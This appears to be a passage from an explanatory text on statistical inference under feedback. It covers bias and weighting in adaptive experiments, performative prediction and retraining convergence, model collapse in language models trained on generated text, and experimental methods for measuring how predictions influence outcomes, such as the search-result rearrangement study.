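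Thompson sampling, another popular rule, has a different difficulty with ties. In each round it draws a value for every option from the current posterior distribution and picks the option with the highest value. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves that the share of draws going to each option tied for best varies from run to run however long the experiment lasts, much as A's share did in the urn with equal crime rates. As a result, the errors in those options' averages don't follow the usual bell curve. Their distribution depends only on the number of tied options, though, so an analyst can simulate it and still calculate valid confidence intervals. This problem doesn't affect the averages of inferior options or of a single best option.

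A planner can also reduce the bias by delaying adaptation. *A burn-in(g) question* (2026) examines trials that assign patients equally for a while before favouring the better treatment. It finds that a longer equal stage reduces the bias in the estimated difference between treatments, which is mostly overestimated. Hadad and colleagues note more generally that analysts can ignore adaptivity in a long experiment if the chance of choosing each option soon stabilises, but they add that this seldom helps in practice, because people tend to use adaptive experiments when they can't make many draws.

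### Weighting by the chance of each choice

Inverse propensity weighting, which could also correct the patrol records, removes the bias by dividing each reward by the probability, at that moment, of choosing the option that produced it. The estimate for an option after T rounds is

(1/T) · Σ Yₜ / eₜ

where the sum runs over the rounds in which the learner chose the option, Yₜ is the reward and eₜ is the probability of that choice given everything recorded before.

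Suppose option A succeeds half the time. In the first 100 rounds the learner chooses A with probability 0.5. In the next 100 it chooses A with probability 0.9 if A started well and 0.1 if A started badly. For simplicity, let A's start be either good or bad with equal chance, and let everything else turn out exactly as expected:

| | Bad start | Good start | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in first 100 rounds | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | |
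| Successes in next 100 rounds | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | |
| Plain average | 25/60 = 41.7% | 75/140 = 53.6% | 47.6% |
| Weighted estimate | (20/0.5 + 5/0.1)/200 = 45% | (30/0.5 + 45/0.9)/200 = 55% | 50% |

After a bad start, each later success counts ten times, because the learner had only one chance in ten of seeing it. The second 100 rounds therefore have as much influence as the first 100, whether A got 10 draws in them or 90. Hadad and colleagues attribute the lack of bias to always dividing by 200, whereas the plain average divides by the number of draws, which depends on A's early results. Before each round, its expected contribution is eₜ × (true mean)/eₜ, which equals the true mean whatever happened earlier.

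Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, treat each participant's possible outcomes as fixed and only the assignments as random. They prove that the weighted estimate is then unbiased for the average over everyone in the experiment, even if the kind of people who take part changes over time. So the method also works when outside causes shift the data while the learner is changing its own sampling.

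Weighting increases the variance of the estimate. If A had 7 successes instead of 5 in its ten late draws after the bad start, the plain average would rise from 41.7% to 45%, but the weighted estimate would jump from 45% to 55%. In Li and Zhao's exact formula, a round contributes to the variance in proportion to 1/eₜ − 1, which is 1 when the probability eₜ is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.1 and 99 when it is 0.01. Bowden and Trippa point out that the weighted estimate of a treatment's success rate can exceed 100%. In Nie and colleagues' simulations of ε-greedy, weighting made the mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, 2.4 to 4 times as large as for the plain average, so the plain average was the better estimate for a single short experiment despite its slight bias.

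Several refinements keep most of the benefit of weighting and reduce its drawbacks. Bowden and Trippa divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds, which keeps the estimate of a success rate between 0 and 100% but brings back a little bias. In a simulated 25-patient trial, the estimate's squared error was about the same as the plain average's, but it became unstable in a larger trial where the chance of assigning a poor treatment fell almost to zero. Another method, augmented weighting, predicts the reward from earlier rounds and applies the weights only to the prediction's errors. The estimate stays unbiased even if the prediction is poor, and a good prediction leaves smaller errors for the weights to magnify. Hadad and colleagues build on this method by giving less influence to rounds in which the option was unlikely to be chosen. Their estimates have a small bias that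 vanishes in long experiments, and they allow ordinary confidence intervals.

All these weighting methods need overlap in every round, and UCB1 doesn't provide it. The record so far determines its next choice, so one option has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. The greedy learner in the three-draw experiment has the same problem. After A fails and B succeeds, A has no chance of being chosen for the third draw, so no later result from A can be given extra weight to make up for the failure.

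For deterministic rules, Wang and colleagues suggest correcting the bias with their formula, which requires knowing σ and how many options tie for best. Nie and colleagues describe a cruder method that works with any rule. The learner draws twice each time it picks an option, uses one result to decide what to do next, and keeps the other for the estimate. The results kept for the estimate don't affect the choices, so their average is unbiased, but they are only half the data.

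A designer who wants to use weights has to build in randomness from the start. With two options and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy rule gives the worse-looking option a 5% chance in every round. No reward then gets a weight above 20, but the learner chooses the worse-looking option in about one round in 20.

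## Prediction models retrained on the outcomes they influence

When a bank charges more interest to applicants with high risk scores, the higher rate helps cause some defaults, and the bank then trains its next model on them. *Performative Prediction* (2021), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, starts from this case and builds a general theory of models that influence what they predict. This differs from a bandit problem, where the learner's choices determine which rewards it sees but don't change the rewards each option gives.

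*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) mentions one possible remedy, which is to predict the risk of default at a given interest rate. This requires overlap, meaning that applicants with the same data must sometimes be charged different rates. If the score alone sets the rate, these applicants always pay the same rate, and the bank never learns whether they would have defaulted at another. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider a second problem harder to fix. Applicants may change their finances to suit the model, for example by altering their payment patterns, and the correlations in the old records then no longer hold.

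### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results if the bank uses model θ. In the notation for interventions, this is the distribution under do(θ). The basic theory assumes that the same model always leads to the same distribution. The bank doesn't know the map and sees D(θ) only for models it has used.

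A loss function ℓ measures how far a model's prediction misses in a single case. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The bank collects data while it uses model θₜ, then chooses as its next model, θₜ₊₁, the one with the lowest average loss on those data. This retraining doesn't directly minimise performative risk. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

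A bank can check whether its model is stable by fitting a new one to its current records and seeing whether the new one does better on those records. This test can't show whether the model is optimal, because records gathered under one model don't show what data another would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to change them.

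### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example works equally well as a simplified loan. Let x be +1 for applicants who have some feature, such as a history of late payments, and −1 for the others. The model predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θx. The true probability is

1/2 + μx + εθx

where μ is the effect of the feature itself and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Let both be 0.2. (Real default rates are far lower, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) The bank starts with θ = 0, which means that it predicts 50% for everyone. The table shows what happens to applicants with the feature, using squared error as the loss.

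| θ in use | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | θ after retraining | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.24 | 0.194 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.248 | 0.189 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.267 | 0.183 |

Retraining sets the new θ to 0.2 plus 0.2 times the old θ, so its distance from 0.25 shrinks to a fifth in each round. In general, the stable model is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε).

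The stable model fits its data perfectly. It predicts that 75% of applicants with the feature will default, and 75% do. But its coefficient of 0.25 overstates the feature's effect, which is 0.2. The other 0.05 comes from the bank's own predictions. To separate the two effects, the bank needs data gathered under different models, not just more records gathered under the same one.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the bank offers financial advice to applicants with high scores and this lowers their risk, so ε is −0.2. Retraining from zero then gives values of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.168, which approach 0.167. This stable model also fits its data perfectly, but its estimate of the feature's effect is too low, much as an estimate of danger from the collision alarm's logs would be.

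The optimal model in the table is off by almost seven points. Its loss is still lower than the stable model's because its extreme predictions push default rates further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering performative risk. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to where predictions are easier. If the bank tested the optimal model on records gathered under the stable one, it would find a loss of 0.194, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, and reject the optimal model. The optimal model's loss falls to 0.183 only after deployment. The model would drift back towards 0.25 if the bank then retrained it in the usual way.

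"Optimal" here means only that the model minimizes the loss. Under this model, 76.7% of applicants with the feature default instead of 75%, which neither they nor the bank would want.

### When retraining converges

Retraining settled quickly in the coin example because the model's influence was weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for this, which depends on three numbers:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If two models are a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
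- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss curves upwards around its minimum, so that its slope changes by at least γd over a distance d.
- **Smoothness, β.** Moving a data point by a distance d changes the slope of the loss by at most βd. The slope must also change no faster than this when the model moves.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

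If two models are a distance d apart, the data sets they produce differ by at most εd. At the best fit for the first data set, the slope of the loss is zero, so the slope at the same point on the second data set is at most βεd. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the two best fits are at most εβd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the models converge to the same stable model. With a factor of one half, ten rounds bring any model about a thousand times closer to the stable one.

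Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle when the influence is stronger. Suppose a forecaster predicts a single number θ, with squared error as the loss, and the outcome is always 1 + εθ. The outcome could be, for example, a price that traders push up by ε dollars for every dollar in the forecast. Here γ and β are equal, so the limit on ε is 1. With ε = 0.5, retraining from zero gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches the stable forecast of 2. With ε = 2, it gives 1, 3, 7 and 15, and grows without bound. The forecast −1 is stable in this case, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there. With ε = 1, no forecast is stable.

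Weak influence on outcomes doesn't guarantee that retraining converges if the loss has too little curvature. In another of the paper's examples, the loss is proportional to yθ, the outcome y is εθ, and the model parameter θ must lie between −1 and 1. Because the loss is linear in θ, its minimum is at one end of the range, and here that end has the opposite sign to the current θ. Retraining therefore jumps between 1 and −1, however small ε is.

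When the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. So if a bank's model has little influence on the data (small ε), a bank that retrains until its model settles ends up close to the lowest loss it could achieve.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation with credit records of 18,357 people. The applicants changed three features, including their number of open credit lines, to lower their scores, but these changes did not affect whether they defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε, even though only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. It did not settle for large values.

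The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) starts from the fact that people react to a model's predictions, not its parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever network produced it. If similar predictions lead to sufficiently similar data, retraining converges to a stable classifier or to a small neighbourhood around one. The proof needs a stricter measure of similarity between data sets, and it assumes that using one model never produces kinds of cases that never occur under another.

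### Finding a stable model under strong influence

Above the limit, better algorithms can help only so much. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player in a game can gain by changing only their own. This is true even for squared error and data that shift in proportion to the model's parameters.

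Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose a school helps every student if the predicted graduation rate is below 50%, and helps no one otherwise. Suppose also that all students graduate with help and none graduate without it. If the model predicts 0%, the school helps everyone and they all graduate. Retrained on that year's data, the model predicts 100%, so the school helps no one and no one graduates. Retraining on the latest year's data therefore alternates between the two predictions forever, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a more abstract example.

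If the school instead retrains on all the years so far, its predictions run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. They never become stable, because a prediction even slightly below one half brings help and any other brings none. But if the school picks at random among these past models, the mixture of models is nearly the best fit to the mixture of outcomes it produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that this kind of randomised retraining reaches stability efficiently without any assumption about how people respond. The hardness result does not apply because the theorem does not require a single stable model.

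### What survives strong feedback

The convergence theorem treats a model's influence as a disturbance that has to be small. In July 2026 Moritz Hardt took a different approach in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* and assumed only that the outcome also depends on something the model can't affect. One of Hardt's examples is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions. The average watch time of video x is then

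s(x) + b · f(x)

where f(x) is the prediction in use, b is the strength of the feedback, and s(x) is the stable signal, such as the watch time that the video's quality alone would bring.

The platform retrains with squared error plus a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction. A penalty of this kind is a form of regularization, which normally keeps a model from fitting noise. Here the new prediction for each video is

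fₜ₊₁(x) = (s(x) + b · fₜ(x)) / (1 + δ)

Without the penalty, retraining multiplies the old prediction by b, so the model's influence grows each round if b is above 1. With the penalty, the multiplier is b/(1 + δ), which the platform can always bring below 1 by choosing a large enough δ. The predictions then converge to s(x)/(1 + δ − b), which is proportional to the stable signal.

Suppose that video A would hold viewers for 3 minutes on its quality alone and video B for 6, that b is 2, and that the first model wrongly predicts 10 minutes for A and none for B:

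| Round | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 4 | B, δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 23 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 49 | 18 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 101 | 42 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 205 | 90 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Limit | none | none | 1 | 2 |

Without the penalty, the predictions grow without bound and A stays ahead permanently. With it, B overtakes A in the third round, and the final predictions have the right ratio of one to two. But they are far too low as forecasts, since people watch A for 5 minutes and B for 10 when the model predicts 1 and 2. On their own, the final predictions show which video is better, but not how long people will watch either one or how much of that time is due to quality.

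If only the ranking matters, the platform can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using a penalty. Hardt proves that the predictions still turn towards the stable signal, however strong the positive feedback, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. Hardt summarizes that if clicks depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on an item's quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. By the same formulas, the remaining error shrinks by about 10% a round, so reducing it to a tenth of its initial size takes about 22 rounds.

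This reassuring result depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt also analyses feedback that varies between items, for which the stable prediction without a penalty is s(x)/(1 − b(x)). Suppose prominence helps video A more, perhaps because it has a more tempting thumbnail, so that b is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. Retraining converges to 15 minutes for A and 12 for B, so the worse video ranks higher. Any penalty above 0.1 would restore the right order. Hardt shows that the platform can also work out b and s for each video from how the video's prediction changes over two successive rounds of retraining, as long as neither b nor s changes over time.

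Hardt also assumes that every kind of input keeps appearing in the data, however rarely. The police urn can violate this assumption in practice, because areas that officers never visit add nothing to the records.

### Language models trained on their own text

The same approach applies to language models whose training data include text that earlier models wrote. A language model gives a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). With unlimited data, training makes these probabilities match the proportions in the training text. If a share λ of the text comes from the previous model and the rest from people, the next model is

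Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ

where P* stands for the proportions in human writing. Each round multiplies the error by λ.

Suppose people follow a certain phrase with a certain word 30% of the time, and the first model does so 50% of the time. If 90% of each new training set is generated text, the next two models use the word 48% and 46.2% of the time, and the model after 22 rounds uses it about 32% of the time. Even a small share of human text therefore eventually corrects the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report an earlier proof that such retraining converges, but it required the amount of generated text to be small. In Hardt's later model, retraining converges with any fixed share of generated text below 100%. The share of human text can even shrink over time, provided that the shares over all rounds add up to infinity, so a share of 1/t in round t is enough but 1/t² is not.

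Developers often add new data to the old instead of replacing it, which makes the correction much slower because the early errors stay in the pool. If every round adds the same amount of text, with a fraction q written by humans and the rest generated, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−q). With q = 0.1, the error left after round 10 halves only by about round 10,000. With q = 0.5, it halves by about round 40.

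These results seem to conflict with research on model collapse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe model collapse as a scenario in which a language model trained on generated text fails to capture important parts of the original distribution. This cannot happen in Hardt's equation. Even at λ = 1, with no human text, the model reproduces itself exactly, without improving or getting worse.

The difference comes from the assumption of unlimited data. Suppose a model only copies word frequencies and generates a training set of 1,000 words. A word that makes up one in every 1,000 words has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of never appearing in that set. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it can never return without human text. Rare words are the most likely to disappear, and the losses add up over many rounds. If people write 100 of the 1,000 words each time,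 the lost word has nearly a 10% chance of returning in each round.

So model collapse is a danger mainly where generated text replaces human text. Hardt's result covers the case where new human text keeps being added. Hardt notes that other researchers also found that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the loop. But the proof gives no bound on the sampling errors of real training sets, and it treats P* as fixed. If people pick up phrases from chatbots, new human text already contains some of the models' influence and can't correct for it.

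### Can anyone predict social events?

Economists argued about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that reliable economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount it, people would act on any forecast published with enough authority, and their actions would make it false. Forecasts of natural events don't have this problem. In a 1935 article on perfect foresight, parts of which appear in English in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), Morgenstern argued that a person with perfect foresight would have to know how everyone's actions affect prices, and how their own future behaviour would affect what others do.

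In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that forecasters can take the effect of a public forecast into account. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters switch to the underdog, so that each point above 50% in the forecast lowers the candidate's result by a quarter of a point. Publishing a forecast of 60% would lower the result to 57.5%, but a forecast of 58% would lower it by two points, to 58%, and so be correct.

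A forecast that stays correct after it is published exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Let R(p) be the vote share that follows a forecast of p. At p = 0 the result can't be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be above it. If R has no jumps, R(p) must therefore equal p for some p from 0 to 1. But a pollster can't use this proof to find that point without knowing R, and the proof fails if voters react to a threshold, for instance by staying at home once a forecast passes 50%.

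*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes both limitations. The forecaster doesn't need to know how people respond to forecasts, and the response may change abruptly as the forecast changes. The forecasts must still influence only the outcomes and not the inputs, and the outcomes must lie within a known range. "Accurate" here means calibrated, so the event happens in 70% of the cases where the forecast is 70%. The forecasts can be calibrated within many overlapping groups of people as well as overall.

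Perdomo's method uses existing algorithms that stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. People who react to a forecast can't be harder to handle than such an opponent. One of these algorithms, K29, adds up its past errors, giving more weight to cases and forecasts similar to the current one. It then picks the forecast that makes this total zero, or a forecast of 0 or 1 if there is none. After n rounds, the forecaster picks one of its n past forecasting rules at random for each new case. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as fast as when forecasts don't influence outcomes.

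Perdomo then shows that a calibrated forecast can be nearly worthless. In the example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is calibrated on average, because the two errors cancel. But the event then happens unpredictably about half the time, and the squared error is about 0.25. A forecaster who always announces 0 is off by one percentage point, but the event happens only 1% of the time and the squared error is 0.01.

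In this example, no forecaster has a higher loss than the calibrated one. The calibrated forecaster is also performatively stable, because no other forecast does noticeably better on the data it produces. The stable and optimal models discussed earlier were close together only because the models' influence on the data was weak. Here the outcome moves almost one for one with the forecast, so stable and optimal models can be as far apart as possible.

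Morgenstern was therefore wrong that influencing an outcome must make a forecast false, at least if forecasts are judged by calibration. But announcing 1 makes the event almost certain, while announcing 0 makes it almost impossible, and both have the same squared error of 0.01. If the event is a loan default, the choice matters a great deal to the borrower, but accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast. Perdomo notes that a forecaster can instead choose a loss function that rewards the outcome itself, but the designer must then decide which outcome is better.

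## How a predictor can measure its own influence

Once the bank's default model has reached the stable coefficient of 0.25, the bank can't tell from its records how much of that figure comes from the model's own predictions. The table gives three causal accounts that fit the records equally well. The first is the true one in the loan example. As before, μ is the effect of a feature such as late payments, ε is the influence of the prediction, and the default rates are for applicants who have the feature.

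| Account | μ | ε | Default rate with θ = 0.25 | Default rate with θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High interest rates cause some defaults | 0.2 | 0.2 | 75% | 70% |
| Predictions have no effect | 0.25 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Financial advice prevents some defaults | 0.3 | −0.2 | 75% | 80% |

The accounts differ only in what would happen if the bank used another model, such as θ = 0.

### Data from a single prediction rule

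Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that the problem is general. They study M(x, ŷ), the true expected outcome for a person with features x if someone set the prediction to ŷ. If the model in use is deterministic, people with features x always get the same prediction, f(x), so the records never pair x with any other prediction.

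A rival theory is that the outcome depends on the features alone and equals M(x, f(x)). This theory matches the true outcome on every record the bank could collect under this model, but it is wrong about the outcomes that other predictions would produce. The effect of predictions is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not determine it. The data lack overlap, as Cheryl's would have if she had eaten a banana on every deficient morning.

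Saving each prediction with its outcome is necessary for measuring a predictor's influence, but not sufficient. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang took census data on incomes, simulated outcomes that depended partly on a model's predictions, and trained a second model to forecast the outcome from the features and the prediction together. Trained on 200,000 examples gathered under one deterministic linear model, the second model attributed the outcomes entirely to the predictions, including the part caused by the features. When the researchers switched to a new predictor, the second model forecast outcomes less accurately than a model trained only on the features.

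The bank could make the same mistake. At θ = 0.25 the default rate always equals the prediction, so a model that treats the prediction as the sole cause of default fits perfectly. If the bank switched to θ = 0, that model would forecast 50% for applicants with the feature, but the true rate would be 70%. A model that ignored predictions would forecast 75%.

### When ordinary records are enough

A predictor's influence can be identified if the features don't fully determine its predictions. The most direct way to arrange this is to add random noise to the predictions, which some systems already do for other reasons, such as protecting privacy. Records from a randomized model can be used to estimate the effect of any new model whose predictions stay within the range that similar people received from the old one. If the noise never exceeds two points, the records are little help in judging a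 model that would change someone's prediction by thirty.

A deterministic model's influence can also be measured if its predictions follow a more complicated pattern than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the outcome is 2x + 0.5ŷ and the model predicts ŷ = x² + x. The recorded outcomes are then 2.5x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that the direct effect is linear can attribute all the curvature to the predictions, which gives an influence of 0.5 and leaves 2x for the direct effect. If the model had predicted ŷ = x, the outcomes would be 2.5x, and the analyst couldn't separate the two effects. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang expect that predictions will often be complicated enough, because modern models tend to be more complex than the relationships they describe. But the analyst has to know from another source that the direct effect is linear, since a direct effect of 2.5x + 0.5x² and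 predictions with no influence would produce the same data.

Their last condition applies to predictions that come as categories. Suppose the bank labels applicants "high risk" above some cut-off. Applicants just above and just below it hardly differ, so if defaults jump at the cut-off and nothing else changes there, the label must have caused the jump. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It measures the label's effect on people near the cut-off. Extending the result to everyone else requires also assuming that the label adds the same amount to each person's risk. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang advise developers who rely on such assumptions to change a model in small steps.

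All three results assume that predictions change outcomes but not features, and that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. Traffic forecasts violate the second assumption. A navigation service that sends one driver down a quiet side street learns how fast the street is when nearly empty, but not how fast it would be if the service sent everyone there.

### Adding noise to live predictions

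If a system isn't random already, its operators can make it slightly random. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine with a classifier that scores how likely a result is to be news. The classifier has learned that news results get many clicks. The search engine features results with high scores, which brings them more clicks and raises their scores further.

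Today's scores and tomorrow's will be strongly correlated with or without this loop, because a result that is news today is usually still news tomorrow. To isolate the feedback, the search engine adds a small random number ν to each score before using it, and later checks whether results with a higher ν have higher new scores. The noise is unrelated to anything about the results themselves, so it can affect the new scores only through the use of the old ones. If the feedback is linear, its estimated strength is

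β = Cov(new score, ν) / Var(ν)

and the standard error of this estimate is about σ / (σ_ν √n), where σ is the natural spread of the new scores, σ_ν is the spread of the noise and n is the number of results. With σ = 0.5, σ_ν = 0.1 and 10,000 results, the standard error is 0.05, small enough to detect a feedback strength of 0.2 easily. An analyst can reduce σ by first subtracting whatever the old score already predicts about the new one.

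The method works even if nobody knows what path the feedback takes. This matters in large systems where many classifiers feed into each other and switching one off might break the rest. In the pilot study, Wager and colleagues used a classifier from a working search engine but simulated the feedback by applying about half a dozen rules to historical logs. They added noise of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which moves a prediction of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points. This let them recover the approximate shape of the feedback, including a jump, though they had assumed the jump's position in advance.

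Wager and colleagues measure how predictions affect the same model's later predictions, not how they affect outcomes. A high interest rate can cause a default without changing any feature that the bank's model uses. Until the bank retrains the model, its later predictions stay the same and the test detects no feedback. To detect this influence, the bank would have to compare the noise with repayments.

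### Assigning predictions at random

Another option is to ignore the model for a while and assign predictions at random. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) proposed doing this before a model is in use, while its developers are collecting data. Each case gets a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, and a standard statistical test then compares the outcomes of the two groups. Comparing cases that an expert or an existing model had rated 0 and 1 wouldn't work, because the two groups would differ even if the predictions had no influence.

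Their main contribution is to work out how many cases such a test needs. If the outcome occurs with probability α₀ after a prediction of 0 and α₁ after a prediction of 1, the number in each group is

N = 3.84 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

for a test at the usual 5% level. If a "high risk" label raises the default rate from 10% to 12%, N is about 1,900. For a rise from 10% to 11%, it is about 7,200. These numbers are optimistic, because N is the group size at which an average result only just reaches significance. A test of that size would miss the effect about half the time, and an 80% chance of finding it takes roughly twice as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the number of cases available.

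The researchers found no data set made for studying how predictions affect outcomes, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position made a significant difference in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so small that random samples of 100,000 records showed it only 52% of the time, so the result for the women's section is weak evidence that position has no effect there.

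Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that the test can miss the influence of a prediction that makes the outcome more likely for some people and less likely for others, because the two effects can cancel in the average. A significant difference therefore shows that predictions influence outcomes, but the lack of one doesn't rule out influence.

Predictions can also change which cases arrive, as when a spam filter leads spammers to write different messages. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this. The test divides the range of a feature into regions, gives neighbouring regions opposite predictions, like the squares of a checkerboard, and swaps them at regular intervals. If cases become more or less common in a region depending on its current prediction, the predictions are probably responsible, since changes with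 outside causes are unlikely to coincide with the swaps. In simulations, the test raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although the significance level was 1%. It also became less sensitive as an ordinary model handled more of the cases.

### Comparing two rounds of retraining

A bank that retrains regularly already has data from more than one model, and Hardt shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that two rounds can be enough to measure the influence of its predictions. In the loan example, successive models had coefficients of 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248. The coefficient rose by 0.04 and then by 0.008, and the ratio of the second increase to the first is 0.2, which is exactly ε.

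This works because each new coefficient is μ plus ε times the old one. Subtracting one round's coefficient from the next removes μ and leaves ε times the previous change. Once the bank knows ε, it can calculate the feature's own effect, μ = 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the stable coefficient, 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, without waiting for retraining to settle. If it trains with a penalty of δ, it has to multiply the ratio by 1 + δ to get ε. The method works even when retraining would never converge.

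This method assumes that the average outcome is a linear function of the prediction in use and that neither the feature's own effect, μ, nor the prediction's influence, ε, changes between rounds. Suppose a recession raises μ from 0.2 to 0.21 before the second round of retraining. The coefficients are then 0.2, 0.24 and 0.258, and the ratio of the second change to the first is 0.45, more than twice the true influence. The bank can't detect the error from these three numbers. If predictions had no influence and the feature's own effect happened to be 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 in successive periods, the bank would see the original sequence and wrongly calculate an influence of 0.2.

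The calculation also assumes unlimited data. With 10,000 applicants per round, the standard error of the ratio would be about 0.15, nearly as large as the influence itself. The error would be larger in later rounds, because the steps shrink as the model approaches stability while the sampling error in each step stays the same.

The bank could protect its estimate from drift by running two models at the same time and randomly assigning each applicant to one. With coefficients of 0.2 and 0.24, the models would predict default rates of 70% and 74% for applicants with the feature, and the actual rates would be 74% and 74.8%. Dividing the 0.8-point difference in outcomes by the 4-point difference in predictions again gives 0.2. A recession would affect both groups alike. Two models that differ more would give a more precise estimate from the same number of applicants.

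### Rearranging search results

People outside a company can sometimes run such an experiment without its help. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price comparison service in search results. The case raised the question of how much a link's position affects clicks. Ordinary click records can't isolate this effect, because Google puts the results it considers most relevant at the top.

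For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension called Powermeter that rearranges the search results page before the user sees it. For each new search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the first three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 volunteers. The researchers kept 45,625 of these. They dropped clicks from each person's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they knew about the study, and clicks on pages the extension couldn't reliably read.

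Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second, a drop of 44%. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. Advertisements and shopping boxes made the effect larger. On pages that normally had a shopping box, the first result received 66% fewer clicks in second place with the box and advertisements than in first place without them. The effect of position seemed even larger on Bing, but that estimate is based on only about 600 searches.

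In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine had ranked these results by clicks, the clicks would therefore have confirmed whatever order it started with. The results also differed in relevance, since Google's first choice drew more clicks in the top place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there. The researchers could separate this difference from the effect of position only because the extension swapped results at random.

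The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. But the Commission's decision reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, which makes the general size of the effect more credible.

The experiment estimates performative power, which Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define in *Performative Power* as the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by choosing among a given set of actions. No experiment can try every action, but the measured effect of any one of them is a lower bound. Google could redirect at least 19 of every 100 clicks by swapping its first two results. For search advertising, Hardt et al. use an earlier study in which the first slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per view than the second. Few people click on advertisements at all, so this small difference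 is an increase of 21%.

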